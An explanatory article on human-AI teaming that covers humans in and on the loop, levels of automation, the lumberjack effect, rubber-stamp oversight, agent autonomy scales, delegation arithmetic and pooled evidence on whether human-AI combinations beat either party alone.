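# Human-AI teaming: how people and AI systems share decisions, and how shared control fails

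## What it means for a person and an AI system to share a decision

Human-AI teaming is work that one or more people and one or more AI systems must coordinate to complete. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine that is mainly about military teams, gives a similar definition. Examples include a radiologist reading scans alongside a detection program and an operator watching over a fleet of warehouse robots. Human-AI teaming is also informally called "bio-silicon collaboration".

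Factory inspection is a simple case of a shared decision. A camera photographs each circuit board, an AI model gives the photo a quality score, and an inspector who sees both can overrule the model. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested this arrangement with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). Every worker judged the same 200 images, 28 of which showed faulty boards, with about ten seconds for each. The score ran from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless), and the researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect. They also said that the model could be wrong, but not how often.

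### The steps of a decision

For each board, a person or machine has to gather information, interpret it, choose whether to approve or reject the board, act on that choice, and later check whether the choice was right. A factory can give each of these five steps to the machine, the person or both.

| Step | Machine | Person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A camera photographs the board | The inspector picks it up and looks | The inspector looks at the board and the photograph |
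| Interpreting | A model scores the image | The inspector compares the board with a faultless one | The inspector weighs the score against what she sees |
| Choosing | Software rejects every board below 90 | The inspector approves or rejects | Software settles the clear cases, the inspector the rest |
| Acting | An arm pushes the board off the belt | The inspector lifts it off | The arm moves once the inspector confirms |
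| Checking | An electrical test finds faults that slipped through | A supervisor re-inspects some boards | Software picks the boards that the supervisor re-inspects |

In the Siemens experiment, the camera gathered the information, the model and the worker both interpreted it, and the worker chose. Nobody had to act or check, because the researchers used stored images of boards whose condition they already knew.

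A factory can automate one step of inspection without changing the others, so the phrase "AI-assisted inspection" can describe many different arrangements. An arm that sweeps away rejected boards changes only who removes them. Software that rejects every board that scores below 90 takes the choice from the inspector, even if she still sits at the same screen and sees the same score. Researchers have ordered such divisions of work into scales of automation, which run from fully manual to fully automatic.

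### In the loop and on the loop

The inspector's role depends on what happens if she does nothing. If the board waits until she presses a button, she is a human in the loop, which means the AI system's decision takes effect only after a person acts on it. If the arm removes the board anyway, and she can stop it or put the board back, she is a human on the loop, which means the AI system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. In their account, a mandatory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine.

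The same person can hold both roles, because each role applies to a particular decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that prompts its driver to confirm lane changes, picks a route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. Similarly, if only boards that score below 90 stop at the inspector's station, she is in the loop for rejections but has no part in the decisions to pass boards, which is where the missed faults are.

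Terminology varies. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the process and a person steps in selectively. It uses "AI in the loop" for systems in which the person decides with the machine's help. The Siemens workers would fall under the second term. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate.

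In an override, a person replaces an AI recommendation with a different decision, as when the model scores a board at 97 and the inspector rejects it. In a handover, control passes from an AI system to a person, or back, as when the camera fails and the inspector continues by eye. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal a person has set. While the inspection model scores one board, an agent might trace a run of bad boards to a supplier, draft a complaint and order replacements. An agent's autonomy level is how much it does between points where a person takes part. The National Academies add that autonomy always means independence from someone in doing a particular thing, so a spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode is highly autonomous in that one respect.

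### What the inspector adds and what she costs

Two rates describe how well a reviewer checks outputs, which for an inspector are boards. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer stops.

Senoner and colleagues randomly assigned their workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that the model flagged as unusual. Both groups used the same model but in different configurations. A configuration is the set of permissions, approval points and displays with which an organisation deploys a system.

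| Who judged the boards | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Faulty boards missed, of 28 | Sound boards rejected, of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.9% | 1.7% | 2 | 3 |
| Worker with score | 82.0% | 4.8% | 5 | 8 |
| Worker with score and heatmap | 93.0% | 0.4% | 2 | 1 |

The false alarm rates follow from the balanced accuracy that Senoner and colleagues report, which is the average of the catch rate and the share of sound boards approved. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% and a catch rate of 92.9%, so it approved 2 × 95.6 − 92.9 = 98.3% of sound boards, a false alarm rate of 1.7%. The board counts are rounded averages.

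Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model on both counts, mostly because when a model is usually right, its reviewer has far more chances to introduce errors than to fix them. The model was wrong about roughly 5 boards in 200. These workers overruled 86.4% of its wrong verdicts, which fixed about 4 errors, but they also overruled 6.5% of its roughly 195 correct verdicts, which introduced about 13. Workers with the heatmap fixed nearly all 5 errors and introduced about 3.

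The setting was mostly realistic, but 14% of the boards were faulty, which is more than inspectors normally see. The heatmap helped differently in a companion experiment with 113 radiologists. Those with a heatmap were more accurate overall but overruled slightly fewer of the model's wrong verdicts than those without one (50.8% against 57.7%).

### Augmentation and synergy

The factory experiment had no group that worked without the AI, so it shows only how the workers compared with the model, not whether the score helped them. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone.

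Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. The combination did better than people alone, which is augmentation, but worse than the AI alone, so there was no synergy. The researchers who ran it also did the experiment with photographs of birds, and there the combination did show synergy, since people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

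The hotel reviews are the more typical result. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments and found augmentation of 0.64 and synergy of −0.23, measured in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Values around 0.5 count as medium. Most of that AI was not generative. In October 2026 the same team published a second synthesis in *AutoAnalysis*, restricted to generative AI and drawn almost entirely from newer studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It put augmentation at 0.53 and synergy at −0.35. Results vary widely between experiments, so neither average is very useful for predicting results in a particular workplace. The synergy figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measure the AI by itself.

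Which comparison matters depends on whether the machine could decide alone. Augmentation is a sensible goal where law or safety rules that out. But an organisation that could let the machine decide alone needs to know whether there is synergy, which most experiments cannot establish.

### From symbiosis to agents

The hope of synergy goes back at least to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think: looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He was his only subject and hoped he was not typical. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle very improbable situations, while computers did the routine work between decisions.

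Licklider distinguished this partnership from the "semi-automatic" systems of his day, whose designers had aimed at full automation and left people the jobs they could not automate. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" that result, including that the leftover work is often harder and the person has less practice at it. Licklider did not think the partnership would last forever. He expected machines eventually to outdo people at most mental work, and guessed that the interim might be 15 years, or 10, or 500.

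Industry mostly adopted semi-automatic control. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, a set of reading notes on a handbook chapter by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, dates the change in process plants to the late 1950s, when computers took over tasks such as keeping a tank filled to a set level and operators moved to monitoring. Pilots likewise came to program aircraft rather than fly them continuously. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the person sets the goals, watches whether operations are normal, and steps in when they are not. The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from the same engineering. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces it to diagrams in which signals run from sensors to a controller and back out to motors, with a person added to the circuit.

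Offices took a different approach. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* credits a 1971 article by Gorry and Scott Morton with defining decision-support systems, software that supplies information or a recommendation and leaves the choice to a manager. The Siemens inspection score follows this approach.

Agents built on language models produce text and recommendations, as decision support does, but they also act. The person becomes a supervisor who approves certain steps or receives the cases the agent passes on. Researchers disagree about whether to call this arrangement a "team". Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the dispute to Licklider, who wrote of the computer as a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 treated it as part of a system for extending human ability. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers "supertool",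 because the user of a tool is clearly in control. The National Academies committee kept "team", arguing that capable systems need coordination, but said the word does not imply that members have equal authority or responsibility.

### Why share a decision at all

One reason for a person and an AI system to share a decision is that they have different information. In breast cancer screening, the software has the image, while the radiologist also knows the patient's history. An inspector can notice dust or a change in the light, either of which can cause an inspection model to make mistakes.

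Another is that they make different errors. Suppose the camera and the inspector each miss 10% of faulty boards, and their misses are independent. If either can reject a board, only 1% of the faulty ones get through. If both miss the same boards, 10% still get through and the second judge adds only false alarms. When the two disagree and one must prevail, someone also has to work out which to believe. People may be able to learn this. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' first review and found that the few that gave participants feedback tended to report synergy.

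The remaining reasons for involving a person apply even if that person doesn't make decisions more accurate. Some laws, including the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act, call for a person. Somebody also has to answer for the outcome. The National Academies cite people's legal and moral accountability for their actions as one reason to keep a person in charge of the team.

### Presence and effect

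A person can take part in a decision without affecting the result. Imagine an inspector who presses "approve" whenever the score is 90 or above and "reject" whenever it is below. She is in the loop because no board moves without her, but the factory ships the same boards it would if the cutoff were applied automatically. Baum and Laux likewise argue that someone who must click "approve" and does so without judgment is a necessary part of the process but provides no oversight. In the Siemens experiment, two of the 56 participants approved all 200 boards, including the 28 faulty ones. Senoner and colleagues excluded these two from the analysis, which is reasonable in an experiment, but a production line has no step that removes such inspectors' decisions.

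*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that degrades into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows. The process is still called "human in the loop" when this happens. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for cases where a company or a writer offers that phrase as reassurance without evidence that the human changes anything.

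*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this arrangement "fictional human oversight" because the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to disagree, and whether, in retrospect, they were able to change outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting oversight as effective only if it makes harms rarer or less severe. A count of overrides cannot establish that. The Siemens workers who saw only the score overrode the model fairly often, but they missed more faulty boards than the model did alone.

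## Dividing a task between people and AI

Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which parts of a task go to people and which to machines. Researchers have proposed several models for deciding this, and handling a supplier's invoice shows how they differ. Suppose a factory orders 1,000 connectors at €4.00 each and the supplier bills it €4,400. Someone or something has to read the invoice, compare it with the purchase order, notice that the unit price has risen to €4.40, decide what to do, and then pay the bill or query it. A buyer at the factory had agreed to the higher price by phone but never recorded it.

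### Fitts's list

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. They judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, generalising from cases and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer could use the list to give each function to whichever was better at it.

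For the invoice, the list sensibly assigns the arithmetic to software and the decision about the extra €400 to an accounts clerk, who might think of phoning the buyer. But it also assigns reading the invoice to the clerk, because only people were good at recognising patterns in 1951. Software now does this routinely, and any such list goes out of date as machines improve. The list also leaves out coordination, such as how the clerk finds out that the software has spotted a mismatch, and whose decision stands if they disagree.

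### Ten levels of automation

In 1978, while studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ordered the possible divisions of control into ten levels, paraphrased here with the invoice as the example.

| Level | What the computer does | The invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The clerk does everything |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists "pay", "pay part", "query" and "reject" |
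| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists "pay" and "query" |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests a query |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It sends the query once the clerk clicks |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It sends the query after an hour unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It sends the query and notifies her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs her if asked | She can look the query up |
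| 9 | Acts, and informs her if its own rules call for it | It notifies her only about large sums |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | She has no part in it |

The clerk is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6.

The scale mostly describes choosing and acting, and has little to do with how anyone gathered or interpreted the information. At level 5, the clerk might have read the invoice and the order herself, or she might have seen only a message that reads "Price mismatch. Send query?"

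### A level for each stage

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this in 2000 by giving each stage of a task its own level of automation. Their four stages match the first four steps of the circuit-board inspection: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The factory could almost completely automate reading and matching invoices, let the clerk decide whether to pay or query each one, and then automate the payment.

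The model also includes criteria for choosing the levels. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (2022), a study of software that routes bug reports at the telecoms company Ericsson, explains that a designer first considers the effects on human performance, then the automation's reliability and the harm its actions could do. The study also points out that the model considers effects on individuals but not on groups. This omission matters in the invoice example because if software sends price queries straight to suppliers, clerks have less reason to have the conversations with buyers that would have revealed the phone agreement.

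The right levels of automation can also change. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected harms to designers who fix the levels in advance. Designers can instead let the levels vary, either automatically ("adaptive" automation) or at the person's discretion ("adaptable" automation). The National Academies cite a review in which adaptable automation generally did better than adaptive automation on workload, performance and user preference, though the review found few studies. With adaptable automation, however, people may be too busy to change the level just when they need to.

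### From operator to observer

An AI agent may choose dozens of actions to settle one invoice, so "selecting an action" is no longer a single stage. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore classifies agents by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | The invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk does the work and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of the contract |
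| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan; the agent compares records while she phones the buyer, and she can take over its part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks her what she knows; she can request changes but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only if it gets stuck or needs a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent settles the invoice; she can read its log and has only an emergency off-switch |

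The phone agreement is likely to come up at level 2. At level 3 it comes up if the agent asks the right question, and at level 4 the clerk may approve a needless query without thinking.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a simple agent that can only use a calculator run unattended. They suggest measuring autonomy by testing an agent alone and then adding human involvement, starting with approvals, until it reaches a set success rate. This measure partly depends on capability, since a more capable agent needs less help to reach that rate.

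*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. But the level is a poor measure of risk by itself. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can do something dangerous after one easy approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. The "user" in their scale can also be another AI agent, so a level 4 system may not have a human approver.

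The same label can also mean different things in different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one in which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and contributes only when a person invokes it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads.

### When the automation fails

Designers can't tell from these scales how much automation is best. To look for an answer, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They combined stage and level into one "degree of automation", which rises when a machine takes on a later stage of the task or does more within a stage. With a higher degree of automation, performance was better in routine operation and worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller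 tree falls harder.

The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the invoice case, software that displays "€4.00 ordered, €4.40 billed" is analysing information, while software that recommends a query is selecting an action. A clerk who gets the recommendation has less reason to look at the order. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a compatible result with pilots. When a computer located and identified targets but the pilots controlled weapon release, the pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation.

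Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. In an invented example, the accounts office with light automation makes mistakes on 2% of invoices when the software works and 20% when it fails. With heavy automation, the figures are 0.5% and 60%. Heavy automation therefore lowers the error rate by 1.5 percentage points when the software works and raises it by 40 when it fails. If the software fails on a share *p* of invoices, heavy automation leads to fewer mistakes overall only when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 40 × *p*, or when *p* is below about 3.6%. If mistakes during failures cost ten times as much as the others, the limit drops to about 0.4%.

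Later work supports the finding only in part. The National Academies included the lumberjack effect among their general findings in 2022. They added that people are more aware of the situation under intermediate levels of automation than under full automation, but generally not by enough to solve the problem. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. In 2020 they reported finding no such trade-off in complex work settings. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the model and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can make it more useful to designers.

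Research on cars is also divided. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found drivers look away from the road much more when automation is on, while others did not. The lumberjack effect is probably best treated as a risk to test for in each workplace, particularly since all 18 experiments predate agents built on language models.

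### Teammates, tools and interdependence

Some critics reject levels of automation altogether. They argue, in the National Academies' summary, that levels imply people and machines are interchangeable, as if a function could move from one to the other without changing the rest of the work. Giving invoice matching to software, for example, changes the clerk's job, because she now has to interpret the software's warnings and notice when it is wrong. Defenders reply that levels make the vague term "semi-autonomous" precise, that the level can change over time, and that designers have to choose one anyway.

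The critics' alternative is to design for interdependence, meaning the ways in which each party relies on the other. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed this into a method called coactive design, which they published in 2014. For every part of a task, the designer works out who can do it, who could help, and what they would need from each other. Three requirements follow:

- **Observable:** each party can see what it needs to about the other's state and knowledge. The clerk can see which order the agent used, and the agent has access to her note about the phone call.
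- **Predictable:** each can anticipate the other well enough to plan around it. The clerk knows that the agent never pays a disputed invoice before the due date.
- **Directable:** each can influence what the other does. The clerk can tell the agent to hold the query, and the agent can ask her to check with the buyer.

This is compatible with using levels. A factory can choose level 6 for price queries, then use the three requirements to work out what the clerk must see during the hour she has to veto.

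Interdependence is also the main reason for calling an AI system a teammate. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) define teaming as pursuing shared goals with divided responsibilities and continuing coordination and negotiation. They screened about 6,000 papers and kept 133, excluding those in which people only used an AI-supported tool. By this standard, many deployed systems are not teammates. In *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 recent works on decision support and concluded that the systems remain largely passive.

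Samu and colleagues want AI systems to be more active teammates, but the evidence they cite gives reason for caution. In one study, conversational explanations raised people's trust in the AI but also made them rely on it too much. In another, a display that marked the relevant parts of medical images improved people's precision without changing their trust. So whether a system feels like a colleague doesn't reliably show whether it improves decisions.

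Shneiderman and others who prefer the word "tool" want people clearly in control, and so do some who prefer "team". Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) favour "team" in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, but say that the word does not imply human-like agency and that people must stay accountable for consequential decisions. The practical question is how much the system should do without being asked, such as whether it should interrupt the clerk to question a payment she has already approved.

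### Reasoning, memory and attention

A framework that Gonzalez and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* divides work by three mental functions instead of by stage. It builds on research on collective intelligence, which studies why some groups perform better than others.

In **reasoning**, the AI tracks goals, points out conflicts and proposes alternatives, while people weigh values and take responsibility. An agent might notice that querying the price conflicts with a company policy of paying small suppliers quickly, and the clerk would decide which matters more. **Memory** includes knowing who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. An agent with a good record of this would suggest asking the buyer who deals with the connector supplier. People still have to check what it retrieves, because language models can present false or outdated information in confident language.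 In **attention**, the AI scans every invoice and flags the unusual ones, and people concentrate on cases that are ambiguous or new.

A fourth element, "meta-coordination", coordinates the other three. People decide who has authority over what, and when to pass a case to someone more senior. The AI monitors whether the process runs as designed.

The framework fills a gap in the older models, none of which has an obvious place for the buyer's unrecorded knowledge. However, it synthesizes other research, and by its own account much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and prototypes. It is also unclear whether dividing the labour improves results on average, since Vaccaro and colleagues describe their comparisons of different processes as exploratory.

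It also resembles Fitts's list in pairing up the strengths and weaknesses of each party. Some entries could become outdated just as quickly, such as the claim that people are better at replanning when circumstances change. Others concern authority, such as the claim that an AI system cannot bear responsibility, and better models alone would not change those. When an organisation reserves a step for a person, it is useful to record whether the reason is ability or authority, because only reasons based on ability need regular retesting.

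### Why the division has to go task by task

Such retesting has to go task by task, because averages hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research work unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two more figures from OpenAI, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments.

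Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt at it takes one hour. If the check catches every failure, and the person must redo a failed task from scratch, delegating the task takes an expected 1 + 3 × (1 − success rate) hours of human time.

| Task | Success rate | Expected human hours (3 without the agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.63 |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 1.84 |
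| Launching training runs | 35% | 2.95 |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | 3.13 |
| Writing serving code | 25% | 3.25 |
| Overall figure for two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | 2.62 |

A manager who relied on the overall figure would delegate everything. If she used the figures for each kind of work instead, she would keep the last two kinds and gain little from delegating the launch of training runs. Her choice also depends on how long checking takes. If a check took half an hour, delegation would save time on every task in the table. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, so an hour of checking may be too little for some tasks.

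OpenAI's rates describe the tasks its researchers chose to hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks the researchers chose. Benchmarks avoid this problem, but Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can score, and so overstate the length of the tasks agents can handle in real work.

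Tasks without a clear test of success may need a different division. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing credit to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the originals reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. The experiment covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, the result fits with Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's researchers used agents for more work across the stages of research between January and August, but rarely for high-level planning.

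### Who decides what in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports the same split between planning and execution on a much larger scale, across about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These shares weight every decision equally, although one planning decision can matter more than many choices about files.

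The split also affects how much the agent does between instructions. It took about 8 actions per instruction when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions itself. It also did more per instruction for users who knew the subject, typically about 12 actions for an expert and about 5 for a novice. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not of programming in general, so an accountant who can specify exactly how a script should reconcile invoices counts as an expert even if she has never written code.

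Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher had them in 28–33%. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Occupation mattered less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, software professionals had verified successes 34% of the time and other users 29%.

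This suggests that the best way to divide a task depends on the person as well as the task, but the evidence is correlational. The comparison accounts for the type and estimated value of the work, but a model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user, which could depend on how well the session was going.

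## Combining a human judgment with an AI judgment

Some decisions do not divide into separate parts. A radiologist and a detection program may both judge the same scan, and if they disagree, someone has to decide which answer to use. In experiments, people usually do better when they see the AI's answer, but the person and the AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone.

### The evidence from pooled experiments

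*AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, draws on 420 papers on generative AI. Its average is 0.53 for augmentation (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) and −0.35 for synergy (−0.52 to −0.18), so neither is likely to be due to chance.

These figures are in Hedges' g, so their size depends on the spread of the scores. If marks on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 means that AI raises the average mark by 5.3 points. If the marks follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. A g of −0.35 means that the human and AI together score 3.5 points lower than the better of the two alone. Because g has no units, researchers can use it to pool experiments on accuracy, speed and quality, but the same value could represent a few seconds saved or several tumours missed.

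Vaccaro and colleagues report an I² of 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy, which means that over nine-tenths of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. One such difference is whether the person or the AI performed better alone, and people gained more from AI when the AI did. This is unsurprising because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, a person with a more accurate AI can improve just by always accepting its answer.

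Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the task tended to show more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). This is weak evidence for dividing work by ability, because the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for their number. In ten independent tests of factors that make no difference, there is about a 27% chance that at least one p-value will be 0.031 or lower. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in their tasks or participants.

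AI agents did most of the work for the synthesis. They screened 15,495 records, read the 2,403 that looked relevant, kept 420 and extracted the figures. An auditing agent built on a different company's model then rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is reassuring, but with only 30 papers checked, the figures extracted from up to about 10% of the 420 could still contain such errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, and acknowledge that different models may make similar mistakes.

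The synergy result seems fairly robust. When the researchers removed 8 outlying experiments out of 54, the estimate shrank to −0.20 but stayed negative. The comparison is slightly biased against human-AI combinations, because researchers identify the better party after seeing the results, and luck tends to inflate that party's score. The augmentation figure has a different weakness. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

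The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found a sharper split by ability. When people were better alone, the combination beat both people and AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Results were more promising for tasks in which people create something, such as a text or an image. Synergy averaged 0.19 for these tasks, against −0.27 for tasks with a fixed set of options, although the figure for creative tasks rested on 34 comparisons and was not significantly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that generative AI might do better because of this difference, but two years later the average for generative AI was no better.

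In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. So what people do when they disagree with the AI can help explain the losses.

### Eight reliance patterns

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts cases into eight reliance patterns. Each pattern has three digits, which show in order whether the person's first judgment, the AI's judgment and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In pattern 101, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept her answer.

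The table applies this to a study in which 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. They gave their own diagnosis, saw the output of a simulated AI system, and then made a final decision.

| Pattern | Person's first judgment | AI | Final decision | Name | Knee MRI readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 82 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
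| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 947 |

"Beneficial over-reliance" means that the person switched to the AI's answer and was right to do so.

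### When the combination beats both parties

Campagner and colleagues define two conditions, where Pr(101) means the share of cases that follow pattern 101:

- **Human correction:** Pr(101) > Pr(010). When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, it is right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic correction:** Pr(011) > Pr(100). When the final decision sides with the AI against the person, it is right more often than wrong.

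Theorem 1 assumes that whenever the person and the AI agree, their shared answer is the final decision. Under this assumption, the combination has synergy if and only if both conditions hold.

In four of the eight patterns (000, 011, 100 and 111), the final decision and the AI's judgment are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect which is more accurate. If the final decision always matches the person and the AI when they agree, patterns 001 and 110 never occur. That leaves 101, where the final decision is right and the AI is wrong, and 010, where the reverse is true. The final decision is therefore more accurate than the AI exactly when 101 is more common than 010. By the same reasoning, it is more accurate than the person exactly when 011 is more common than 100.

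Theorem 4 drops the assumption about agreement. People do sometimes reject an answer that they and the AI share, so patterns 001 and 110 have to go into the count. Each 001 case is a gain over both parties and each 110 case is a loss to both. Synergy then occurs exactly when

Pr(101) − Pr(010) > Pr(110) − Pr(001), and

Pr(011) − Pr(100) > Pr(110) − Pr(001).

The right-hand side is the net loss from rejecting shared answers. If it is zero, the two inequalities reduce to human correction and algorithmic correction.

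### The knee MRI study

The MRI counts total 1,548 readings. The radiologists' first judgments were right in 1,181 of them (21 + 202 + 11 + 947), or 76%. The AI was right in 1,242 (238 + 46 + 11 + 947), or 80%. The final decisions were right in 1,196 (1 + 46 + 202 + 947), or 77%. The AI's output therefore helped the radiologists a little, but the AI alone was right more often.

Algorithmic correction held because the radiologists were right 46 times and wrong 21 times when they switched to the AI's answer. Human correction failed because they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times when they rejected the AI's answer and kept their own. Those cases put the final decisions 36 correct readings behind the AI. Patterns 001 and 110, in which the final decision reversed an answer that the radiologist and the AI had shared, widened the gap to 46.

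Combining the two judgments could have improved accuracy a lot. The human, the AI or both were right in 1,465 readings, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 95%.

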